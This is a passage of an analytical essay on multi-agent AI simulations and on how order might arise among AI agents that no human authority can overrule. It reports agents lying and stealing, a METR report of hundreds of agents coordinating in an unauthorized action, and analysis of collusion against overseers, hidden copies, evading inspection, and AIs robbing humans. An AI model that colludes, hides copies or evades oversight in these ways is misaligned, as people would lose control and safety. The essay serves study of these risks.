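In four runs with the same settings, all the agents ended up under a single ruler. In one of these runs it took 21 days. Dai and colleagues then varied the settings, and across 85 runs they compared what agents did before and after everyone had submitted to the same one:

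| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

This result supports Hobbes less strongly than it appears to, because the rules account for much of it. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought its subjects with it, so if A had submitted to B, and B later submitted to C, then A belonged to C as well. The number of independent agents could fall but never rise, and eight submissions were enough to leave one ruler. If there were a one-in-three chance each day that some independent agent gave in, this would take 24 days on average. Under such rules, almost any tendency to give in eventually produces a sovereign. Unlike Icelandic farmers, who could leave their chieftains, and pirate crews, who could vote out their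 captains, these agents had no way to leave or remove a ruler.

The ruler did not have to be strong. Strength scores differed so little that an agent two standard deviations above the average would beat one equally far below it only about 69 percent of the time. Once one agent had submitted to another, their relative strength no longer mattered, because the program did not let a subordinate refuse a superior's robbery.

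The agents also had no other way to protect themselves. They could not warn each other about a robber, pay compensation or help a neighbor fight. Each remembered only the last 30 events in which it had taken part. Norms, feud and customary law each depend on something these agents lacked, so the experiment can't show that agents would choose a sovereign over them.

The agents probably did not start in scarcity, although Dai and colleagues say they did. A day's farming yielded a random amount of food between zero and the number of units of land an agent held. With ten units of land, an agent harvested five units of food on an average day and needed one. Hunger is therefore a poor explanation for the early robberies. The agents more likely robbed each other because the prompt told them to want social status, and winning fights raised it.

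Other results depend less on the rules. Robbers waited longer before trying again if their last victim had resisted, which suggests that resistance deterred them somewhat. When agents could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to unite under a ruler, and some never did. Dai and colleagues also restricted the model to its most probable answers, which they treat as making agents more predictable, and at one such setting the agents only robbed and resisted. Agents therefore united under a sovereign less reliably than the four matching runs imply, and Dai and colleagues call the result "structurally Hobbesian" rather than a model of any real society.

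### Five worlds for fifteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents many more ways to interact. They could talk, publish articles, record whom they trusted, pay one another and propose laws. The researchers work for the startup that built the platform, a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 commands.

They ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. Everything else was the same, including the agents' roles, such as "risk researcher" and "community anchor". The main rules were:

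- **Survival.** Energy drained constantly, and an agent died when it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three, and every few days they voted on whose achievements deserved more.
- **Crime.** Agents had commands for punching, stealing and arson, all labeled illegal. A theft took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, and everyone nearby learned who had done it.
- **Government.** A proposal passed with 70 percent of the vote. It could amend the constitution, create a new agent or remove an existing one.

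Agents could file complaints at a police station, but there was no police force, so punishing thieves was up to the residents. The platform's four system agents ran the town hall, wrote a newspaper, and reviewed articles and computer code.

The crime counts below come from the company's announcement, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
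|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The survival column is a poor measure of order because agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the town hall, and a punch could not kill anyone. The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 45 crimes a day, yet everyone survived in one and nobody in the other. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke the law, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and never cast a vote.

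The Claude town came closest to order. On the first day its agents passed a dozen measures, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public claims must be testable. Over the whole run, they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favor. Akkil and colleagues regard so little dissent as a sign of rubber-stamping.

The Claude town did less well on honesty. In 18 messages, the highest count in any town, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when credit records showed it still had some. But the Grok town had four such messages in its four days, about the same daily rate. One lie sent to five neighbors counted as five messages, so the Claude town's 18 messages came from only a handful of separate episodes.

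The prompts partly encouraged the crimes. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do it, just before calling physical violence criminal. They also told the conflict mediator to create real stakes through "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist to "take what you can". These instructions were the same in all five towns, so they can't explain why the models behaved so differently, but they make the crime totals a poor guide to how often agents would steal or fight without such encouragement.

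### When different models share a town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compare how often each model broke the rules there and in its own town:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
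| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

They conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of those around it and attribute the change in the Grok agents to a mostly law-abiding majority.

Other explanations are possible. Grok agents filled every role in the Grok town but only three in the mixed town, so the comparison partly reflects different instructions. Retaliation may also have mattered more than norms. Violence in the Grok town began when one agent punched another, who immediately hit back. Within 90 minutes, a third agent had robbed the second, who threatened to put a bounty on the thief. A Grok agent in the mixed town had fewer neighbors who were likely to retaliate.

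Emergence AI focuses more on the Claude agents and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but this does not match the records in the paper. A Gemini agent named Flora had been burning buildings for days, and had burned both the library and the home of a Claude agent named Kade twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole credits from it twice. Those were Kade's only offenses in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none.

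Kade retaliated against the agent that had wronged it, as a Shasta County rancher might after several polite complaints had failed, and did not start robbing its other neighbors. The retaliation did not deter Flora, who burned twelve buildings on the twelfth day.

Kade's three offenses are too few to show that the agent had changed. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name and role committed no offenses in 1,826 actions. If Kade had been equally likely to offend per action in both towns, all three offenses would still have occurred in the mixed town about a third of the time. The other nine agents in the Claude town committed no offenses either, which makes a real difference more likely, but nobody there burned down houses, so residents had little to avenge.

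Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offenses that the paper attributes to individuals in the mixed town. The third Gemini agent committed only three, although it was the conflict mediator and its instructions called for confrontation. The choice of model evidently affects how an individual agent behaves but does not determine it.

Crime in the mixed town eventually leveled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten had died by then, which is a simpler explanation. Mira died when the town voted to remove it, with Mira itself casting the deciding vote.

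Exact figures from the mixed town deserve little weight. The paper's 237 offenses do not match the company's 352 crimes, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and say the broad outcome was consistent, but they give detailed results for only one run of each. They used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and newer versions have since replaced those models. The company also built the platform, chose the measures and picked the runs to present.

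*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) treats the results as a warning to businesses and calls Claude's town the most socially stable. Akkil and colleagues are more careful and say the study does not support statistical claims about which model is best. They released their prompts and records so others can check the work.

### Paying to punish

Public goods games leave out the town, the weather and the arson, but they allow much clearer measurements. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a version in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had let people choose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and the program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6. The agents could not talk to each other, and their identifiers changed every round, so none of them could build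 a reputation.

The experiments took place in early 2025 and compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A free rider is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding decisions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
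| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 1 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 1 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 5 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. Consistent with this, the o1-mini agents chose the group with sanctions only 28 percent of the time. One explained that without a way to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing was the best strategy. That is the textbook answer for a single round, but it left the o1-mini agents with about 40 tokens a round, while the GPT-4o agents earned 48.

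The o3-mini results make the conclusion less certain. If reasoning itself caused free riding, more reasoning effort should have produced more of it, but the agents free rode less at medium effort than at low. The jump at high effort comes from a single run, in which seven agents were reacting to one another. Something else about how OpenAI trained the o1 models may explain their behavior.

The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the human experiment, players gave about five punishments for every three rewards. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o agents almost never punished.

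Rewards are a costly way to discourage free riding. Suppose all seven agents are in the group with sanctions and six of them contribute everything. The seventh keeps 20 tokens by contributing nothing and loses only 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6, from its share of the pot, so it gains 15.4. If each of the other six spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, making free riding unprofitable. With rewards, the six would have to promise it at least 16 tokens for contributing. They would have to pay this reward every round, but would spend nothing on punishment as long as the threat worked.

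The groups of ordinary models cooperated anyway, so they had little need for deterrence. It is less clear how they would have coped with a determined free rider, because every agent in a group ran on the same model.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tests whether models adjust to the other players at all. This working draft by an independent researcher uses six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models. The game has the same rules as the one Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran in 16 cities. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size and other settings, with 24 groups in each.

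Human contributions usually decline over the rounds, as people notice free riders and give less. Contributions from models of every size stayed level or rose. The models cooperated more when told that the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but they did not start cheating in the last round when Teo told them which round it was. Teo infers that the models recall a typical response to a type of game instead of working through the specific game they are playing.

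If that is right, their cooperation is less secure than it looks, because an agent that keeps contributing whatever the others do gives them no reason to cooperate. The finding may not extend to stronger models, however. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso, also from 2026, in which 25 models played 38 games and did start cheating in the last round.

### The platform as sovereign

All these experiments used a program to enforce the basic rules, and no agent could resist it. Agents in the public goods games could not hide their tokens to avoid a punishment or dispute the amount. The subordinates in *Artificial Leviathan* could not rebel, no matter how many there were.

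The agents in Emergence World seem to govern themselves, so the platform's role is easiest to miss there. When the town hall voted to remove Mira, a system agent that the residents could neither see nor attack carried out the decision. Nobody had to go and find Mira, and it could not barricade itself at home with its friends. Hrafnkel's enemies had to enforce the decision against him themselves, and this was the step where private enforcement most often failed.

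The platform also kept perfect records. One agent falsely boasted of having rewritten the credit ledger, but no command allowed this. Agents could not bribe anyone to change the ledger, whereas a cheat might bribe the judge in the model of the Champagne fairs. Agents could write new commands for themselves, but only if the town hall approved and a system agent had reviewed the code. They added two across all five towns, both minor.

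Even when all the agents in a town agreed, they could do only what the platform allowed. Late in the run, the survivors in the mixed town voted to create a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and two of the survivors published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

These platforms fit the definition of a sovereign, because they could overrule any agent at any time. The experiments can show how agents behave when a sovereign leaves some crimes unpunished, but not how they behave when nobody can overpower them. *Artificial Leviathan* could come closer to testing this if its rules were changed to let subordinates take back their submission and join forces against the ruler.

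## Whether these arrangements could hold among AI agents

In the simulations, a program could overrule any agent at any time. The harder case has no such program, only several AI agents or coalitions of agents, none strong enough to overrule the rest. No human authority can overrule them either, so nobody can switch them off, retrain them or cut their power.

This rules out a single AI that controls everything, but not every form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he counts a strong set of global norms that provides for its own enforcement as one. AI agents with a very successful self-enforcing arrangement could therefore form a singleton without having a sovereign.

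The parties also have to be separate. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats all copies that work toward the same end as pieces of one AI. On that view, copies with the same goal count as one party, however many there are.

Today's AI agents are far from operating without a sovereign, because they run on computers that companies own, in places that states govern. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no valid society of AI agents exists yet, and that existing systems have only some of the properties one would need. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) observes that no software agent yet sets its own goals without an overall goal from its developers. The closest present case is the open internet,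 where agents with different owners deal with one another. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) points out that no single party there can impose rules on all the agents, but each agent still has an owner who is subject to a state.

### Copies and changes of name

A Maghribi trader who embezzled money could not take on a new identity, but an AI agent might return under a new name or send out a copy with no visible link to itself.

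An entry fee would help deter agents from cheating once and starting again under a new name. If an honest deal is worth 3 and cheating is worth 5, any fee above 2 makes this unprofitable. But an honest agent that makes a thousand helpers would have to pay the fee a thousand times. The alternative is to make the creator answer for its helpers. In Ruan and Zhang's design, every agent, tool and sub-agent inherits a link to the human owner of whatever created it.

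Without human owners, an agent that made copies of itself would have to answer for them, much as Nuer kin and prison gangs answered for their members. None of these works draws that comparison. An agent has more control over its copies than a man has over his brothers, so liability should restrain it more. But Nuer knew who a man's brothers were, whereas an agent could hide that it had made a copy. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh ask in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) what institutions markets full of such agents would need. Some way to connect an agent to its past conduct seems to be needed before most of the others.

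### Records that others can trust

The judge in the model of the Champagne fairs needed no force because traders could consult his records. AI agents could share far more complete records and sign their messages so that nobody could forge them. They would still have to rely on accusations to learn of misconduct that no record captured.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when language-model agents can report one another. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or fished from a shared lake. Half of them ran on ordinary well-behaved models. In one set of runs, the other half ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings. At first, any report removed the agent it named.

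The badly trained agents broke the rules more often. They also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to do so. In the marketing and chatbot settings, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a neighbor's overfishing hurt them.

Ye and Steinhardt got better results by scoring each agent's reliability over time and raising the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best system removed half as many good agents as the simple one while removing the same share of bad agents. This supports the old idea that a person's record is better evidence than a single accusation. But the environment kept the scores and removed offenders, and no agent could resist. Agents without a sovereign would need to agree on who keeps the scores, and then act on the scores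 themselves.

### Equality when strength changes quickly

Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal, and Nuer sections restored a balance by joining the weaker side. Both the equality and the balance depend on strength changing slowly enough for others to respond.

The faster AI agents improve, the more of an advantage a given head start provides. Suppose two agents improve at the same rate, but one is always six months ahead. If their strength doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as strong as the other agent, and under Hirshleifer's formula with *m* at 1 it gets 59 percent of contested resources. If their strength doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as strong and gets 98 percent.

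Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that one AI will pull away like this. He follows a model in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AI that improves its own software could set off an explosion in capability. Assadi thinks *r* may be about as likely as not to exceed 1, but he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent because there would be no time to build many more chips during one, and AIs would have to generate their own training data. These are personal estimates from data he calls extremely noisy, and Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. *If Anyone Builds It* considers a single dominant AI plausible but calls the question hard to predict.

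Slow growth would not be enough if rivals could not judge each other's strength. Assadi notes that parties may be unable to prove what they can do without giving away an advantage. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, two groups disarmed because everyone could see everyone else's weapons, but AI agents might have to negotiate without that information.

### Punishing something with a backup

Anyone could kill an Icelandic outlaw, who had only one life. An AI agent with a backup may lose only the time since its last save if it is destroyed. Killing it would then be a weak punishment, and the threat of killing it a weak deterrent.

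Of the other sanctions, confiscation and exclusion transfer best to AI agents. Iceland also confiscated an outlaw's property, and an agent would still be harmed by losing what it needs, which includes computers, electricity and probably trading partners. A backup is little use without a machine to run it on. But confiscation means taking computers from an owner that may defend them.

Although backups weaken punishment after an attack, they could also make peace easier by reducing the motive to strike first. This is an inference from the human cases, and none of these works makes it. In the earlier example of two armed households, a household that got −10 if attacked while waiting would attack once it thought the chance of being attacked was above one in twelve. An agent that can restore itself elsewhere loses much less. If it gets 0.5 instead of −10, it does better to wait as long as the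 chance is below two thirds. Its backup can also retaliate, as a dead man's brother could.

### How much the future is worth

Shasta County ranchers put up with stray cattle partly because they expected to be neighbors for decades. AI agents don't age, and they could deal with each other far more often. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of being obsolete within a year. Its discount factor δ is at most 0.5 if it deals with a partner once a year, but about 0.998 if they deal every day.

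But a high δ is not enough if cheating once could bring control of everything. With the usual payoffs, honesty requires a δ of at least 0.5. If the temptation rises from 5 to 5,000, the required δ rises to 0.9996, which is more than even daily dealings provide. An agent that expects to soon overtake its rivals also has a reason to break its word, because it will no longer need them. Pirates could postpone the end of their partnership by setting a high savings target, but no such rule would help against a partner who expects to become too strong to punish.

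### Coalitions

Iceland's 39 chieftaincies provided some protection only while they had many different owners. Protection among AI agents may likewise depend on how many of them are independent, and a thousand agents might amount to only three independent parties.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated in an unauthorized action. Assuming that AI agents will find large coalitions too hard to form is therefore unwise. The report is weaker evidence about rivals with different goals, because agents of the same kind working on similar tasks have less to disagree about.

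Large coalitions could help keep order by uniting against an aggressor, but they could also use the same cooperation to exclude newcomers, which is what Cowen feared from protection firms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways that groups of AI agents can go wrong into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Anything that makes agents better at keeping agreements should reduce the first two but may make collusion easier.

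### Programs that read each other

Two computer programs might escape Hobbes's problem of who performs first by reading each other before they act. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 as *program equilibrium*. Each player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma submits a program, and each program sees the other's code. The simplest example, later called CliqueBot, takes two lines:

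```
If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

A program can cooperate with a copy of itself and defect against any other program. If both players submit this program, both copies cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits something else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable without reputation or an outside enforcer, even though the players will never meet again.

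According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibrium can support any individually rational outcome, meaning one that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. This includes very unequal outcomes. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

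CliqueBot is also fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that two slightly different versions will defect on each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that this happens even if the only difference is that one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

A more flexible program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which says, roughly, that if a system can prove that a claim would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the claim. Here the claim is that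 both DupocBots cooperate, and a proof of it would make them do so.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its proof system, DupocBot defects against CupodBot, a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds proof of defection. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, and the paper proves that two programs related in this way must make opposite moves. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it never cooperates with a program that defects on it.

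| Programs | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot and an identical copy | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| CliqueBot and a slightly different version | Both defect | 1 and 1 |
| Two DupocBots with a high enough limit | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | 5 and 0 |

Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. To avoid simulating each other forever, each cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs the simulation. This works for two players, but with three, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

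All of this assumes that an agent will run the code it shows. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their behavior without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could see any code, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Testing an agent instead of reading its code has the same weakness if the agent can tell when it is being tested. In experiments where programs had only partial information about each other, more transparency led to more cooperation.

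Real AI systems are much harder to read than a two-line program. Assadi notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than software whose behavior can be proven. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that AIs could redesign themselves to be easy to inspect, or supervise the building of a third AI that both sides trust. Assadi calls such an AI a treaty bot and objects that one side might hide a back door in it, or be unable to check the other's work. A further problem, which neither source raises, is that a treaty bot strong enough to overrule both its makers would be a sovereign. A weaker one could report violations, but others would have to punish the violators.

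Inspection also can't show what an agent has left out, such as a hostile copy running on a different machine from the honest program that was inspected.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

A *smart contract* is a program that executes a deal when its conditions hold. It normally runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, so neither party can stop it alone. If two agents each deposit money and one wrongs the other, the contract can pay the wronged agent, provided it can identify which agent that is.

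In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang propose a system for governing agents with different owners. The agents propose and vote on rules, which become smart contracts. Software carries out the work, and people judge disputes and impose sanctions. An agent must put down a deposit before it can work, and it can lose part of that deposit for misconduct. If the deposit is 100, the penalty is 40 percent of it, and the chance of detection is one half, the expected loss is 20, so the penalty deters only cheating that would gain less than 20.

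This design protects self-government but also limits it. Agents can write contracts for particular tasks, but people write the constitution and the procedure for making rules, and agents can't change either. The guarantees rest on eight assumptions, including that the blockchain works properly, the records are complete and enough of the human judges act in good faith. Ruan and Zhang accept that no defense remains if most of the working agents turn hostile and the judges are compromised too. Their planned experiments cover up to 1,000 agents, but the April 2026 version of the paper reports results only from small pilot studies.

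The hypothetical has no human owners or judges, so AgentCity would lose most of what makes its sanctions work and keep only the deposit. A contract can take money that an agent has already deposited, which could support a good deal of trade, but it can't stop an agent from seizing the computers that run the blockchain. Like the judge at the fairs, the contract depends on traders wanting to come back.

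### Would such an order protect people?

Order among AI agents might still leave people in danger. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed private law under antitrust rules, argues in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* that robots which need law among themselves would have reason to respect human property too. His argument comes down to five premises:

1. A large group could always agree to rob or kill a small one. Working people could do this to retirees today, but they don't.
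2. Organizing such an attack is costly, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile.
3. The first attack makes the next one easier to organize. Everyone who joins in therefore has more reason to fear becoming a victim later.
4. A group with many ties to the rest of society is especially hard to attack. Its members hear of the plan early, retaliate, or suggest a different victim, and their loss hurts the people who deal with them.
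5. Robots could be in the same position toward humans, if they gain power gradually and peacefully, live and trade among people, and keep to the law that people use among themselves.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends making the line between "them" and "us" less noticeable and using the same peacekeeping institutions on both sides of it. Without assuming that robots care about people, he concludes that they would then have no more reason to exterminate humans than humans have to exterminate retirees.

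Assadi develops the third premise by noting that the rest of the United States could seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property but would destroy confidence in everyone else's property rights. Unlike some versions of the argument, his does not assume that AIs will want to hire people, because humans could live entirely on income from what they own. He admits that AIs might settle on another rule, under which property belongs only to one supreme AI, only to entities that coordinate extremely well, or only to AIs.

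His historical evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories in 1918–21. That case shows the harm of making almost everyone's property insecure during a civil war. The question about AIs is whether they could rob one group while everyone else still felt safe.

In AXRP's podcast interview *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Daniel Filan objects that AIs might take property only from those who no longer produce anything. Assadi replies that if AI keeps improving, every AI may one day become obsolete, and it will want its savings to be safe when that happens. He also asks why, if upgrades could save AIs from obsolescence, humans could not be upgraded too. Filan answers that AI systems may be much easier to modify than human brains.

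They disagree about whether an AI's gain from joining the robbery would outweigh the added risk to its own property. Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and its share of human property would be worth 5. It gains by joining only if the precedent raises its own chance of losing everything by less than five percentage points. If AIs become vastly richer than people, that share shrinks relative to what the AI already owns, and the robbery becomes less tempting. But if all the AIs regard humans as a special case, the precedent adds almost nothing to their own risk, and even a small gain is enough to make joining worthwhile.

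If Anyone Builds It expects AIs to treat humans as a special case. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not lose his neighbors' trust, because nobody considers it theft. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. An AI might not even need to guess whether a partner that robbed humans would also rob it, because it could inspect the partner's mind. The comparison is not entirely fair to Hanson, whose argument starts with humans and AIs under the same law, whereas hens never owned property.

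Human history still gives the reply considerable support. Pirates kept the peace on board while robbing everyone else, and the Nuer paid compensation within a tribe while raiding the Dinka. Hanson could answer that those victims were outsiders from the start. The expulsion of England's Jews in 1290, despite their royal charter, is a harder case for him, though neither side discusses it. Magna Carta continued to protect other people, who did not have to fear being next because the victims were a clearly distinct group.

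Hanson's condition of integration therefore matters a great deal. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues expect an economy of AI agents to develop with little planning and many connections to the human economy. Those connections would help meet Hanson's condition, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that they could also spread economic crises. Assadi thinks people are in most danger if they suddenly meet a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs, and cites the British destruction of Aboriginal society in Tasmania.

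Hanson's argument also assumes that AIs can't coordinate too well. If they can read each other's code and make binding promises, they can keep the peace among themselves without relying on a general rule against theft. They could then agree to rob only humans. Duclaux and colleagues study transparency partly because cooperating AIs might collude against the people who oversee them. Hanson's argument requires AIs to coordinate well enough to uphold a common law but not well enough to agree on an exception to it, and none of these works shows that they would stay within those limits.
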